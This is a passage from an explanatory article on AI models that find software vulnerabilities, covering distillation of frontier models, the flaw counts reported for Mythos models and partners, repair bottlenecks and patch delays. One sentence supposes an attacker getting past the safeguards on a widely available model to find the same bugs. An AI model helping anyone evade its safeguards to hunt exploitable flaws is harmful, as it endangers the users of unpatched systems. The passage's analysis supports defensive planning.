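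Restricting access might lengthen the lag a little, because imitators would have fewer of a model's answers to copy. Developers can train a model cheaply on the outputs of a better one, a technique called *distillation*, and the White House official Michael Kratsios has said there is evidence of Chinese distillation campaigns on an "industrial scale" against American models. Restricting access helps least with widely available models like Fable, which have to answer millions of ordinary questions.

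### What defenders do with the time

The usual reply is that a few months are valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems. By June, Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, based on self-reports from some participants. One analyst at the consulting firm Booz Allen reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job the firm says used to take a larger team several months.

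Finding a flaw helps the defender only if somebody fixes it, and Anthropic hasn't published how many of the 129,000 are fixed. Suppose an organisation finds 1,000 flaws a month but has enough staff to check and repair only 400. After a six-month head start, it has closed 2,400 flaws and has 3,600 open. It would gain more from extra repair staff than from a better model. Anthropic expects verification to become a bottleneck and advises organisations to assign more people to checking and repairs. It has also offered $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

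Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says each round of work on the Firefox browser with a new Claude model has left fewer and subtler bugs. However, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results on Mozilla's measures of finding vulnerabilities, so fixing everything one model finds doesn't make software safe from the next. The head start is most useful if defenders have the newest model while attackers have an older one, because defenders can then fix the flaws the older model would find.

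That advantage may be smaller than it sounds. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other leading model it tested. The other five in six had therefore each been found by at least one of those models. An attacker who got past the safeguards on a widely available model, or obtained a good open one, might find many of the same bugs.

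Fixes also take time to reach users. When a browser company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and anyone who hasn't installed the update is still vulnerable. OpenAI's Chrome test used flaws that were already public, and even Sol, the lighter version of GPT-6.2, succeeded in 50.5% of attempts. A hospital that takes three months to install updates could lose most of the time that staged release gained for it.
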